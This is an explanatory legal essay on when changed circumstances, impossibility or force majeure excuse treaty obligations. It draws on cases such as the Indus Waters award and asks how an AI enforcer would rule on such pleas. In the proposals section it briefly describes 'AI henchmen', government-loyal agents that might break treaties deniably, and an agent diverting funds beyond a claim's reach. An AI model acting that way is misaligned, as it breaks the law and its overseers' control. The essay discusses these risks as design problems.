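# Excusing treaty obligations for changed circumstances, impossibility or force majeure when an AI enforces the treaty

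## How treaties excuse non-performance, and what an AI enforcer would do

A treaty is an agreement between states under international law, and the basic rule of treaty law is that states must keep the agreements they make (*pacta sunt servanda*). Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties says that every treaty in force binds its parties and that they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state may not cite its own internal law to justify a failure to perform, so a government whose parliament refuses the money must still do what it promised. A United Nations conference adopted the convention in May 1969, and it came into force in January 1980. Much of it also binds states that never joined, because those rules are customary international law. The United States, which signed but did not ratify the convention, treats it largely as a statement of existing law.

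International law accepts that a state may sometimes fail to perform a treaty obligation without committing a breach. The legal grounds for this differ a good deal, but "excuse" is used here for all of them. The best known are fundamental change of circumstances (events have transformed the bargain), supervening impossibility (something indispensable to performance has disappeared) and force majeure (an outside event has made performance materially impossible). Governments plead these grounds to one another, and courts and tribunals sometimes rule on them. How an AI system should handle such a plea is a newer question, and for now a hypothetical one, because no AI system enforces a treaty against states. Writers on AI have begun to propose systems that would. A system that can punish breaches needs some rule for excuses, even if the rule is to ignore them.

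Suppose two states share a river, and their treaty obliges the upstream state to release 100 units of water a month from its dam. They have also empowered an AI system, the AI enforcer, to detect breaches of the treaty and apply the agreed consequences. It reads the gauges at the border and applies a penalty for any shortfall. In July the gauges show 70 units, and the upstream government replies that a landslide has blocked the dam's outlet. The gauges would show the same 70 units if the landslide were the whole cause, if the government had also kept back some water for its own farmers, or if it had ignored its engineers' warnings about the slope for ten years.

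### Three effects of an excuse

A successful excuse can end the treaty, suspend it, or leave it in force and remove the wrongfulness of one failure to perform. The law of treaties, most of it in the Vienna Convention, determines whether a treaty still binds a state, and the law of state responsibility determines what follows when a state does not perform a treaty that does bind it. The Vienna Convention leaves out responsibility for non-performance. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law, covered it in the Articles on State Responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely accept them as a statement of customary international law.

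The commission's commentary on the articles uses the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France to illustrate the separate roles of the two bodies of law. In its 1990 award, the tribunal used the law of treaties to determine whether the two states' agreement was still in force. It then used the law of state responsibility to determine the consequences of any breach, including whether any circumstance removed the wrongfulness of France's conduct.

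Fundamental change of circumstances and supervening impossibility belong to the law of treaties, and either can end or suspend a treaty. If an earthquake permanently drained the upstream lake, the river treaty might end, along with the duty to release water. If the lake were empty but likely to refill, suspension would fit better, because it would pause the duty to release the 100 units and later restore it. Neither result is automatic. According to the United Nations commentary, supervening impossibility terminates a treaty only if at least one party decides to terminate it. An AI enforcer would therefore have no authority to treat the treaty as over just because it detected that the lake was empty.

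Force majeure affects a particular obligation, whereas supervening impossibility affects the treaty from which the obligation comes, although the same facts can support both pleas. The articles list force majeure among six circumstances that preclude wrongfulness, along with consent, self-defence, countermeasures (a response to another state's prior breach), distress and necessity. According to the commentary, these circumstances operate as "a shield rather than a sword", meaning that a state can use one to defend against a claim for breach but not to release itself from the treaty.

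The International Court of Justice made the same distinction in 1997 in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case. Hungary had stopped work on dams it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia on the Danube, and it pleaded necessity, the claim that a state had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The Court held that even a proven necessity would not have ended the treaty. The treaty might be dormant while the necessity lasted, but the duty to comply would revive as soon as the necessity ended.

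Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility adds two qualifications that matter when calculating a penalty. First, the duty returns "if and to the extent" that the excusing circumstance no longer exists. If workers have cleared enough of the landslide by August for the outlet to pass 80 units, the upstream state owes at least those 80, and the plea can cover no more than the remaining 20. Second, the article leaves open whether the state must compensate the other side for material loss. A downstream state whose crops failed in July might still have a claim to payment, even if July's shortfall was not a breach.

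### Four questions behind one penalty

When the AI enforcer applies a penalty for July, the result presupposes an answer to each of four separate questions.

- What does the treaty require? The answer is 100 units, provided the treaty is in force. Under Article 13 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an act is no breach unless the obligation binds the state when the act occurs.
- Did the state do it? This is compliance verification, and the gauges settle it: the state released 70 units and fell 30 short.
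- Does an excuse cover the shortfall? The answer depends on the landslide, on what caused it, and on what the upstream state could have done about it.
- What consequence follows? It might be the agreed penalty, compensation without any finding of breach, or nothing.

Ending or suspending the treaty reduces what it requires from 100 units to none. Force majeure leaves the requirement at 100 and the reading at 70, and affects only whether the shortfall counts as a wrong. Software that confused the two would make errors in later months. If it recorded July's landslide as a change in the amount due, it might not restore the 100 units once the outlet was clear. It would also keep fining a state that no longer owed anything if it recorded the end of the treaty as a one-month waiver.

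The parties can also write the hardship into the duty itself. They might agree on 100 units a month, or 60 whenever the reservoir is below a stated level. The United Nations commentary distinguishes excuses from conditions like this, which the obligation specifies and which must exist before any question of wrongfulness arises. A term that automatically relaxes a duty when a measurement crosses a threshold is a trigger clause. It is part of what the treaty requires, so an enforcer that applies one does not have to consider excuses.

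Proof is another difficulty. In a dispute between two states, the one that alleges a breach must in principle establish the other's responsibility. But a state that relies on force majeure or another circumstance precluding wrongfulness has the burden of justifying its own conduct. The practical reason, according to the commentary, is that often only that state knows all the facts that might excuse it. For example, the upstream government's engineers can inspect the outlet, but the downstream government's engineers usually cannot. The AI enforcer can verify compliance using instruments that both sides accept, but to judge the excuse it may have to rely on evidence from the state that would be penalized.

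States today seldom settle all four questions together. A government fails to perform and gives its reasons, and another government protests. The dispute may then run for years, and it reaches the International Court of Justice only if both governments have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Often nobody with authority over both sides ever rules on the excuse. An enforcer that applied its penalty at the end of each month would have to rule within weeks, or penalise the state first and hear its plea afterwards.

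### Two proposals for binding states with AI

Interest in AI enforcers comes from an old problem in international politics. Two hostile states can nearly always find a settlement that both would prefer to war, since war is costly even for the winner. A standard account in political science is that they fight anyway because each conceals its strength and neither can credibly promise to keep the settlement once the balance of power shifts. A rising state cannot bind its own future government, so a declining rival may prefer to fight while it still can. Within a country, the government eases this problem by punishing people who break their contracts, but no comparable power stands above states.

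The most far-reaching proposal, a 2026 one that its author labels speculative, would have AI fill that place. Rival powers would hand their hard power, in effect their control of weapons, to an AI system that enforces a settlement among them. The attraction is that such a system might come with strong guarantees that it would follow a specific set of rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. The rivals' own AI systems would work out the terms. To overcome mutual suspicion, they could jointly train a new system, inspect one another's weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), or hold the weights in joint custody. Small agreements would come first, and the author expects them to grow into comprehensive and permanent ones.

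The author concedes that inspecting weights does not by itself reveal how a system will act, that one side might subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, and that the settlement would serve whoever held power when it was made. A critic has objected that rising stakes could just as easily push a frightened state into war before any deal is ready. A settlement meant to last forever will also eventually run into events that nobody foresaw, and the proposal does not specify what the enforcer should do when a party can no longer perform, or when the bargain has changed so much that its makers would not recognise it.

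In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi instead propose that the AI agents each state runs for itself, in logistics, intelligence, military planning and other work, should carry out that state's instructions loyally but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty. No outside system would police or fine states. In the river case, the software that operates the upstream dam would refuse a minister's order to hold water back. The treaty text would serve as a technical limit on what the agents do, but the treaty would still bind only states. Such an agent would be of little help if a landslide blocked the dam's outlet, because it can refuse an order to withhold water but cannot release water through the blockage.

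Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that states could then trust one another's compliance with less intrusive inspection. They also want to rule out what they call AI henchmen, agents loyal to a government but indifferent to law, which might break a treaty to that government's advantage while the government denied ordering it. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3*, describes a similar problem between two companies that consider sharing the profits of advanced AI. One company fears that the other's AI agent will send the money directly to shareholders, where no claim can reach it, so the deal is unlikely to happen. The post proposes that both companies use only law-following agents, let a neutral third party inspect them, and resolve any ambiguity in the agreement in favour of more constraint.

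That last term would greatly affect excuses, although the post does not discuss them. Pleas of excuse tend to depend on vague words, and under such a rule the party pleading an excuse would lose whenever the text was ambiguous.

*Treaty-Following AI* also leaves the matter open. Maas and Olasunkanmi list withdrawal, derogation (a party's release from some of its duties, typically in an emergency) and reservations among the unanswered questions about treaties of this kind. They say that having different versions of a treaty for different parties need not be a problem, as long as each agent can tell which provisions apply to its own state. But when an excuse is contested, the parties disagree about which provisions apply. The upstream government says July's duty does not apply to it, and the downstream government says it does. Maas and Olasunkanmi also consider today's AI agents too brittle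 and unreliable for anyone to implement the scheme directly.

There are four views on how an AI enforcer should handle such a plea. It could honour only trigger clauses, which excuse a state only when a measurement written into the treaty crosses a threshold. It could judge the plea itself, using the legal tests a court would apply. It could find the facts and leave the judgment to people. Or the treaty could allow no excuses, but let a state leave at a set price or call for new terms when performance becomes too hard. People mostly disagree about whether anyone can reduce an excuse to checkable facts, whether AI systems judge such matters well, and who should have the power to make decisions that no party can defy.

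## Fundamental change of circumstances: the Article 62 test and its cases

Suppose that no landslide has blocked the dam and the upstream government could release all 100 units in July. It argues that it no longer has to, because it signed the treaty fifty years ago, when the lake was fuller and the valley had a third of its present population. This is a plea of fundamental change of circumstances, and Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sets out when it can succeed. An AI enforcer's gauges are of little use in deciding the plea, because the two governments agree about how much water crossed the border and disagree about whether the treaty still binds the upstream government.

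### From implied term to rule of law

The doctrine's older name, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"), goes back to medieval canon lawyers, who held that a promise bound its maker only while the circumstances behind it lasted. Writers on the law of nations applied the idea to treaties as an implied term, one the parties had never written down but must have intended, under which the treaty lapsed when those circumstances ended.

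Governments invoked changed circumstances when they wanted to get out of a treaty. In 1870 Russia renounced the clauses of the 1856 Treaty of Paris that kept its war fleet off the Black Sea, arguing that much had changed since the treaty was signed. The other powers met Russia in London a few months later. They declared that no state could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties, then agreed to drop the clauses.

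*Unilateral Abeyance*, an Indian legal commentary published by Bar and Bench, cites three later examples to show that states accept the doctrine as customary law: China's termination of an 1865 treaty with Belgium, France's argument in the *Free Zones* case, and the United States' abandonment of a 1930 convention on how heavily ships may be loaded. These examples are better evidence that states plead the doctrine than that the plea succeeds. In *Free Zones*, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, rejected France's plea on the facts in 1932 without ruling on the doctrine itself.

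The International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention in the 1960s, kept the doctrine but discarded the implied term. Its 1966 commentary describes an objective rule of law, based on equity and justice, that applies whether or not the parties to a treaty would have wanted it. The commission left the Latin phrase out of the article to mark this break. It wanted such a rule because a treaty may last for decades and become unfair to one side. If the other side refuses any change, the burdened state may act unlawfully unless the law gives it a way out.

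The commission also worded the article negatively. A party may not invoke a fundamental change unless it meets the conditions, so a tribunal starts from the position that the treaty stands.

### The conditions and the exclusions

Article 62 has five elements, and a plea fails if it lacks any of them.

The change must be to circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty, so a failed expectation does not count. If the two river states expected rainfall to increase and it stayed the same, no circumstance has changed. Showing a change also requires a baseline, but few treaties record the circumstances at signature or identify which ones mattered.

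The change must be fundamental, but the convention does not define that word. The commission's members disagreed about whether a government's change of policy could ever qualify. They accepted that it normally could not, but some thought alliances might be an exception, because neither side might want the treaty to continue if one ally's politics swung to the opposite camp. The commission's final text did not expressly exclude policy changes.

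The parties must not have foreseen the change. Read literally, this depends on what a few negotiators actually expected, perhaps sixty years ago. Tribunals seldom have good evidence of that, and it is tempting to ask instead what the negotiators could have expected. That test is harder for the state making the plea to meet, because many changes that nobody foresaw were foreseeable.

Article 62 refers to the consent of "the parties", so the old circumstances must also have been an essential basis of each party's consent. The plea fails if the upstream government signed only because the lake was full and the downstream government neither knew nor cared.

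The last element is that the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations that the parties still have to perform. The test concerns the duty itself, not how much the state wants to escape it. A release of 100 units might have been a tenth of the lake's outflow at signature and nearly all of it now, which would make the duty very different even though the number is the same. If the lake is as full as ever and the upstream state just has more farmers to supply, the duty is unchanged, though more burdensome. Instruments could help an AI enforcer more with this element than with the others, but they would measure only how far the outflow had fallen, not whether the fall was radical.

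Even a plea that satisfies all five elements fails if the treaty establishes a boundary. The commission feared that a rule meant to allow peaceful change would otherwise cause dangerous friction, and it intended the exclusion to cover treaties that cede territory as well as those that draw a boundary. The plea also fails if the change results from the pleading state's own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation it owes to a party. Changes that a state causes without such a breach are not excluded. An upstream government that lowered its lake through decades of lawful irrigation could therefore still make the plea, though it would struggle to show that it had not foreseen the result.

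A state that wants only to suspend a treaty must meet the same conditions as one that wants to leave for good. A state that meets them may invoke the change, but it must then follow the rules on notice and disputes.

### Iceland's fishing limits and Hungary's dams

In 1961 the United Kingdom and Iceland settled a fishing dispute. Britain accepted a 12-mile Icelandic fishing zone, and Iceland agreed that either government could take a dispute over any further extension to the International Court of Justice. A decade later Iceland announced a 50-mile zone, and Britain went to the Court. Iceland refused to appear, saying in a letter that the 1961 agreement no longer bound it because foreign fleets were exploiting the waters around Iceland more and more heavily.

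The Court ruled on jurisdiction in the *Fisheries Jurisdiction* case in February 1973. It treated Article 62 as in many respects a statement of existing custom, although the Vienna Convention was not yet in force. Iceland was trying to escape its promise to let judges settle a dispute over wider limits. Heavier fishing might bear on how wide the zone should be, but the Court saw no need to decide at that stage whether the change was fundamental. The plea failed because the change had not radically transformed the promise, which covered exactly this kind of dispute. The Court said Iceland would have had to show that performance had become "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". It reached the same result in a parallel case brought by West Germany. Iceland enforced its 50-mile limit regardless, claimed 200 miles in 1975, and reached an agreement with Britain in 1976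 largely on its own terms.

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the dispute over the Danube dams, Hungary appeared before the International Court of Justice to defend its May 1992 declaration ending its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia. Besides necessity and impossibility, it argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, and it pointed to four developments. The two countries had been socialist states integrating their economies in 1977, but by 1992 both were moving to markets. The project also looked less profitable, scientists knew much more about the damage it might do, and environmental law had grown.

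In 1997 the Court rejected these arguments under different elements of the Article 62 test. The treaty's purposes were to produce energy, control floods and improve navigation. The political conditions of 1977 were relevant to the treaty, but the Court did not think they were linked closely enough to those purposes to be an essential basis of consent. It took the same view of the economic system. The expected profit might well have shrunk, but nothing in the record suggested that it had shrunk enough to transform the parties' obligations radically. The Court did not regard new environmental knowledge and law as completely unforeseen, and three articles of the treaty, on water quality, nature and fishing, already allowed the parties to take such developments into account when carrying it out.

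This means that the more carefully states provide for change in a treaty, the less room they leave for an excuse, because judges can send them back to those clauses. The Court also found that the changes Hungary cited fell short even when considered together. It took the negative wording of Article 62 to indicate that the plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

### The suspension that a court upheld

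A plea of changed circumstances did survive judicial review in *Racke*, which the European Union's Court of Justice decided in 1998. The European Community had signed a cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in 1980 that lowered tariffs on Yugoslav goods, including wine. War broke out in Yugoslavia in 1991, and that November the Council, which represents the member governments, suspended the concessions. Racke, a German importer, received a customs bill charging the full rate on Yugoslav wine. It challenged the suspension in the German courts, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

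The Court of Justice accepted that the customary rules on changed circumstances bound the Community and that an importer could rely on them. Because it considered the rules complex and some of their concepts imprecise, it asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error in applying them, and it found none. Peace in Yugoslavia and institutions able to carry out the agreement throughout its territory had been essential to the cooperation. Racke, the importer, objected that the Community could have kept granting the lower tariffs because some trade continued. The Court replied that the doctrine does not require performance to be impossible, and that there was no point in granting preferences to stimulate trade with a country that was breaking up.

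The case for radical transformation in *Racke* is weak by the standard of *Fisheries Jurisdiction*. Charging a low tariff on wine was the same duty in 1991 as in 1980, and no harder to perform, even if it had lost its purpose. A court deciding the matter afresh might have rejected the plea. Yugoslavia did not take part in the case, so the only party arguing against the suspension was a wine merchant. The designers of an AI enforcer would have to choose how closely it examines a government's own assessment, and *Racke* suggests that this choice can matter as much as the facts.

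### India, Pakistan and the Indus Waters Treaty

The most recent ruling concerns the Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in September 1960 with the World Bank as broker. India received the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin, and Pakistan received most of the water of the three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which reach it through Indian-controlled territory. On the western rivers, India may build only run-of-river hydroelectric plants, which work with the natural flow and store little water. According to Outlook India's *India-Pakistan Water Row*, the treaty's caps on storage and its rules on spillway gates and outlets were meant to keep India from ever being able to hold back or release large volumes at will. The treaty stayed in operation through several armed conflicts between the two countries.

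On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Jammu and Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any involvement and said it was open to a neutral investigation. On 23 April, India announced that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

India gave its legal reasons in a letter of 24 April, which Pakistan (2025) later reproduced in a submission to the arbitrators. The letter referred to earlier notices in which India had asked to modify the treaty because of fundamental changes since 1960. India cited a much altered population, the need to develop clean energy faster, and other changes in the assumptions behind the sharing of the waters. It also said that terrorism had created security uncertainties that kept it from making full use of its rights, and that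 Pakistan had breached the treaty by refusing to negotiate. Pakistan replied that international law does not provide for the "abeyance" of a treaty, and that India was exploiting the attack to force the renegotiation it had wanted all along.

#### A tribunal that India does not recognise

Pakistan had begun arbitration against India years before, in August 2016, over the design of two Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. That October India asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert, who decides technical differences under the treaty. The bank paused the appointments for both proceedings, then completed them in 2022. According to The Wire, India has refused ever since to take part in the arbitration, on the ground that the treaty does not permit parallel proceedings on the same issues. The five-member Court of Arbitration unanimously rejected that objection in July 2023. The Permanent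 Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague, acts as the tribunal's secretariat, though many newspapers use its name for the tribunal itself.

In May 2025 the tribunal asked both governments how the recent events affected its work. Pakistan's reply in June covered the defences and excuses that might help India, its opponent, under four heads: fundamental change of circumstances, material breach by Pakistan, countermeasures, and the effect of armed conflict. The tribunal held that month that it remained competent, because its authority came from the consent both states gave when they ratified the treaty.

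In March 2026 Pakistan asked for a ruling on the treaty's status and for limits on construction at Ratle. The tribunal held a three-day hearing in April. India did not respond to the tribunal's invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The arbitrators worked out India's position from its letters to Pakistan and to the neutral expert and from its officials' public statements, and did not treat its silence as a concession.

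#### The award of 31 August 2026

The tribunal ruled unanimously that the treaty remained fully in force. It published its press release before the award. *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026) reports that on 1 September Pakistan's government noted that the full text had not yet appeared. Press accounts from those days therefore only outline the reasoning. The most detailed is ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026).

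The arbitrators first found that the word "abeyance" does not occur in the treaty and has no technical meaning in international law, so they treated India's declaration of abeyance as an attempt to suspend or terminate the treaty. The treaty gives neither party a right to do that alone. It continues until the two governments change or end it by another treaty.

The tribunal then asked whether general international law gave India a ground that the treaty did not. India had invoked its sovereignty, but the tribunal found that no rule lets a state drop a treaty on that basis. India had also complained that Pakistan would not negotiate amendments, but the treaty requires neither side to negotiate them, and the correspondence showed that Pakistan had been willing to discuss adjustments. Pakistan's objections to Indian power plants did not breach the treaty either, because it provides for objections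 and dispute settlement.

The tribunal acknowledged the gravity of the terrorism allegation and assumed for the sake of argument that it was true. It held that sponsoring attacks would still not be a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of the rivers. It also saw no evidence that attacks had prevented India from building on the western rivers, where India has completed several plants and is working on more.

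The tribunal considered five developments that India relied on for its plea of changed circumstances and found that none met the conditions. They were population change, greater demand for energy, better dam-building methods, climate change and the growth of cross-border terrorism. According to ThePrint's summary, the changes were foreseeable in 1960, were not central to the parties' consent, or did not radically alter India's obligations.

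One can guess which part of the test each change failed. Population growth and the demand for electricity probably failed because they were foreseeable, and IPRI, a Pakistani think tank, argues that both population growth and climate change were. Terrorism, like the political changes in Hungary's case, is serious but not closely related to the treaty's purpose. It is harder to argue that negotiators in 1960 could have foreseen climate change. But the treaty divides the basin mainly by river rather than by fixed volumes, and India's duties are largely to let the western rivers flow and to build within certain limits. A drier or less regular river makes those duties more burdensome for India without changing what they require.

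If the summary is accurate, the tribunal asked whether the parties could have foreseen the change, whereas Article 62 requires that they did not foresee it. The difference may not have affected the outcome, since the other elements were also missing. It would matter a good deal if an AI enforced the treaty, because someone would have to program it with one version or the other.

The tribunal rejected two remaining grounds more briefly. It found that no international armed conflict existed between the two states at the time, and that a treaty of this type would continue to operate during one anyway. It also found that the abeyance did not qualify as a countermeasure, partly because it would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent the parties from resuming performance and disable the treaty's dispute settlement procedures.

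In a separate order, the tribunal told India not to pour concrete above certain levels in Ratle's dam wall and power intake until 90 days after the neutral expert decides whether the design complies. The tribunal expected that decision in July 2027. Removing reinforced concrete later would be very difficult and expensive. The tribunal rejected two other measures Pakistan had requested, and work on the rest of the project could continue.

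#### India's answer

Some Indian commentators had viewed the plea more favourably. *Blood and water cannot flow together*, from the Indian news agency IANS, said India's action was well founded under both the doctrine of changed circumstances and the law of countermeasures. Bar and Bench was more guarded, describing Article 62 as the only ground available to India, and a limited one. The most interesting argument, in the Hindustan Times opinion article *Muddied legal waters of the Indus Treaty*, is that the treaty runs on notices, drawings, inspection visits, data tables and meetings, which need a minimum of reciprocity and good faith that may no longer exist in the security situation of 2026.

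This at least connects the change to what the treaty requires of India, which the appeal to population growth does not. If India has to receive inspectors from a state it believes is sponsoring attacks, that is arguably a different duty from receiving them from an ordinary neighbour. But the same procedures had survived open war between the two countries, so it is hard to argue that they ever depended on trust.

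India's government did not address the reasoning. On the day of the award, its foreign ministry said that the World Bank had set up the tribunal in breach of the treaty, that the tribunal had no jurisdiction over India's sovereign decisions, and that the abeyance remained in force. The objection to jurisdiction is serious. According to Hindustan Times, the treaty sends technical differences to a neutral expert and disputes to arbitration, and one paragraph suspends the route to arbitration while an expert is dealing with the matter. On that reading, Pakistan could not take an engineering complaint to arbitration by relabelling it a dispute. The article acknowledges that a state's absence does not establish whether a tribunal has jurisdiction. International tribunals proceeded without the United States in the *Nicaragua* case and without China in the South China Sea arbitration. When Turkey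 stayed away from the *Aegean Sea* case, the International Court of Justice examined consent and found that it had no jurisdiction.

The award has changed little on the rivers. Outlook India reported that India had begun to flush silt from existing reservoirs without giving Pakistan the notice the treaty requires, and had revived a barrage on the Jhelum that it shelved in 1987 after Pakistan objected. India still lacks the canals and large reservoirs needed to store or divert a significant share of the water, and those would take years to build. The tribunal cannot compel India to comply, Ranjan observes in *India and Pakistan’s water treaty was active for more than six decades*, but Pakistan can use the ruling to seek diplomatic support, much as the Philippines did after winning its case against China. Pakistan has started to do so by circulating a letter citing the award to United Nations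 Security Council members, and India rejected the letter on 22 September, according to Khan (2026) in *The river in between*.

If an AI with its own means of punishing breaches had enforced the treaty, India could not have ignored the result. But India's main complaint, that the wrong body made the decision, would have remained. A state could make the same complaint about an AI system if it believed that the other side, or a third party, had set the system up in breach of the agreement.

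### Ukraine and the Mine Ban Convention

Governments also rely on Article 62 where no court is likely to hear the case. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which Ukraine ratified in 2005, forbids its parties to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. Its Article 20 lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, but a party that is in an armed conflict when the six months run out remains bound until the conflict ends. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all at peace, gave notice of withdrawal in 2025. Ukraine could not leave this way because it had been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. In July 2025 it instead informed the United Nations that it was suspending the operation of the convention, citing a fundamental change of circumstances.

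Ukraine's argument is strong. Ukraine accepted the ban in peacetime. Russia never joined the convention and has laid vast numbers of mines across Ukraine, so the ban restricts only the defender. Ukraine's government maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it ratified the convention. A lawyer for Ukraine might add that Article 20 of the convention restricts withdrawal but does not mention suspension, which Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows.

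The main difficulty is that the convention is about weapons of war, and its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. The drafters plainly considered a party that wanted to leave in the middle of a war and decided it should stay. If that party could suspend the convention, the restriction on withdrawal would have no effect. The requirement of radical transformation is also a problem, because going without mines is a far greater burden on Ukraine now than it was in 2005, but the duty not to lay them is the same. Russia was already outside the convention when Ukraine joined, so its absence is not a change.

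A tribunal would probably reject the argument that the drafters had wars in mind but not an invasion of this size, and that foresight is a matter of degree. The argument has more moral than legal weight after *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where the Court asked whether developments were "completely unforeseen".

Several other parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension. The issue was still unresolved when the parties held their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025. The meeting can discuss a dispute, offer its good offices and recommend a procedure, but it cannot give a binding judgment on Article 62. The convention does not send disputes to a court automatically, and Ukraine continued to fight the war while it was unsettled whether the ban applied to it.

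### Why the plea almost never succeeds

Neither the International Court of Justice nor its predecessor has upheld a plea of fundamental change of circumstances, although the present Court accepts the doctrine as law. The Indus tribunal also accepted the doctrine in 2026 without upholding a plea. In *Racke*, the European Court of Justice accepted such a plea, but only after limiting its review to manifest errors of assessment.

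Pleas under Article 62 rarely succeed, partly because a state must satisfy five elements together and the wording presumes against it. The cases that reach judgment are also an unrepresentative sample. When both sides see that a treaty no longer makes sense, they usually renegotiate it, as the powers did for Russia in 1871, and the matter never reaches a tribunal. The pleas that tribunals hear come largely from states whose partners still think the bargain is a good one. The judgments are therefore better evidence of how contested pleas fare than of how often changed circumstances undo a treaty.

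The International Court of Justice's decisions on changed circumstances would also be a poor guide for training or testing an AI enforcer, because a program that automatically rejected every such plea would have reached the same result as the Court each time without considering any element of Article 62.

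## Impossibility of performance and force majeure

The upstream government claims that the landslide prevented it from releasing the other 30 units due in July. It does not object to the bargain itself. Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, on supervening impossibility, and Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility, on force majeure, deal with claims of this kind. Both are narrower than the everyday idea of impossibility, so the upstream government could lose under either even if it released all the water that would pass the outlet.

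### What Article 61 requires

Article 61 lets a party end a treaty or withdraw from it when performance has become impossible because an object indispensable to carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. The drafters had physical objects in mind, such as an island that sinks, a river that dries up, or a dam or power station that collapses.

Article 61 requires that the lost object be indispensable to performing the treaty. If the upstream state can send 100 units through a second channel, it cannot invoke Article 61 for the loss of its main outlet, however expensive the second channel is to run. The loss must also be permanent to justify ending the treaty, since a temporary loss justifies only suspending it.

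In the English text, "permanent" may describe only the disappearance or the destruction as well. The difference would matter if an earthquake flattened a dam that engineers could rebuild in six years. The French text, which is equally authentic, uses a plural adjective (*disparition ou destruction définitives*) that covers both nouns, so the loss of a dam that the state can rebuild would probably justify only suspension. To apply that reading, an enforcer would need an estimate of whether anyone could rebuild the dam and how soon, which the gauges at the border cannot provide.

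A state also loses the plea if the impossibility results from its own breach of the treaty or of another international obligation owed to another party. Carelessness alone does not defeat the plea. If the upstream state's dam collapsed because it was badly built, the state would lose its Article 61 plea only if the poor workmanship breached an international obligation to the downstream state.

### Hungary's "practically impossible task"

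Hungary also pleaded impossibility when it declared an end to the treaty on the Danube dams. It argued that nobody could oblige it to perform a practically impossible task, namely to build works on its own territory that would do irreparable environmental damage. Hungary was physically able to build the works, and its real claim was that it could not do so without causing harm it was unwilling to accept. It told the court that the lost "object" was a joint economic investment, compatible with protecting the environment, that the two states would run together.

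The International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) rejected this reading of Article 61, partly because of the article's drafting history. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, states considered a proposal to extend the article to cases such as a state's inability to make certain payments because of serious financial difficulties. They recognised that such difficulties might remove the wrongfulness of not paying, but refused to make them a ground for ending or suspending a treaty. They kept the narrower wording, which made it unlikely that environmental harm would qualify either.

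The Court did not decide whether an "object" can be a legal arrangement such as Hungary's joint investment. Even if it can, the judges thought this one had not definitively ceased to exist, because the treaty's environmental articles allowed the two governments to negotiate a new balance between economic and ecological needs at any time. They added that if the two states could no longer operate the project jointly, this was originally because Hungary had not built most of its share. The exclusion for a state's own breach therefore applied to Hungary.

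The question the Court left open affects many treaties. If "object" means only physical things, Article 61 will hardly ever apply to a treaty on tariffs or extradition, because such a treaty doesn't depend on something like a lake or dam that could disappear.

### The elements of force majeure

Force majeure can apply even when no object has been lost. Under Article 23, a failure to perform is not wrongful if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made performance materially impossible in the circumstances. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a force is irresistible if the state could not avoid or oppose it by its own means. An event is unforeseen only if the state did not foresee it and could not easily have done so. This test is stricter than the wording of Article 62, which refers only to what the parties foresaw.

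The article covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, so a hurricane that forecasters had tracked for a week could still qualify as an irresistible force. The force or event must also have caused the impossibility. If the upstream state had already decided to withhold 30 units in July, a landslide that blocked the outlet the same week would not obviously excuse it.

The cause can be natural, human or a mixture of the two. The commentary mentions earthquakes, floods, drought, loss of control over part of a state's territory through insurrection, and devastation by a third state's army. A drought that leaves too little water in the lake to release 100 units may make performance impossible. If the lake still holds enough, but releasing it would ruin the upstream state's own harvest, the government still has a choice, so force majeure does not apply.

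Successful pleas tend to involve simple facts. States have accepted the excuse when damage or bad weather forced a government aircraft into foreign airspace. In the *Lighthouses* arbitration, Greece had requisitioned a French company's lighthouse in 1915, and enemy action later destroyed it. The tribunal found force majeure and rejected the company's claim to have the lighthouse restored. Burundi's plea against a Libyan investment company failed because Burundi's own unilateral decision had caused the supposed impossibility. According to the commission, many unsuccessful pleas of impossibility came from states for which performance had become more difficult but not impossible.

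The commission also says that force majeure requires considerable difficulty, but less than Article 61 does. After the landslide, for example, the river, the lake and the dam all still exist, so the upstream government would struggle to show that it had permanently lost anything indispensable. But it could still have been unable to release the last 30 units in July.

### When the state helped to cause the event

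The main weakness in the upstream government's plea is that its engineers warned about the slope for ten years. Article 23 withdraws the excuse if the situation is "due" to the conduct of the state that relies on it, alone or in combination with other factors. For this exclusion to apply, the state's role must be substantial, according to the International Law Commission's commentary. A state may still rely on force majeure if it contributed unwittingly, by doing something in good faith that it might have done differently with hindsight, provided that this did not make the event any less unforeseen.

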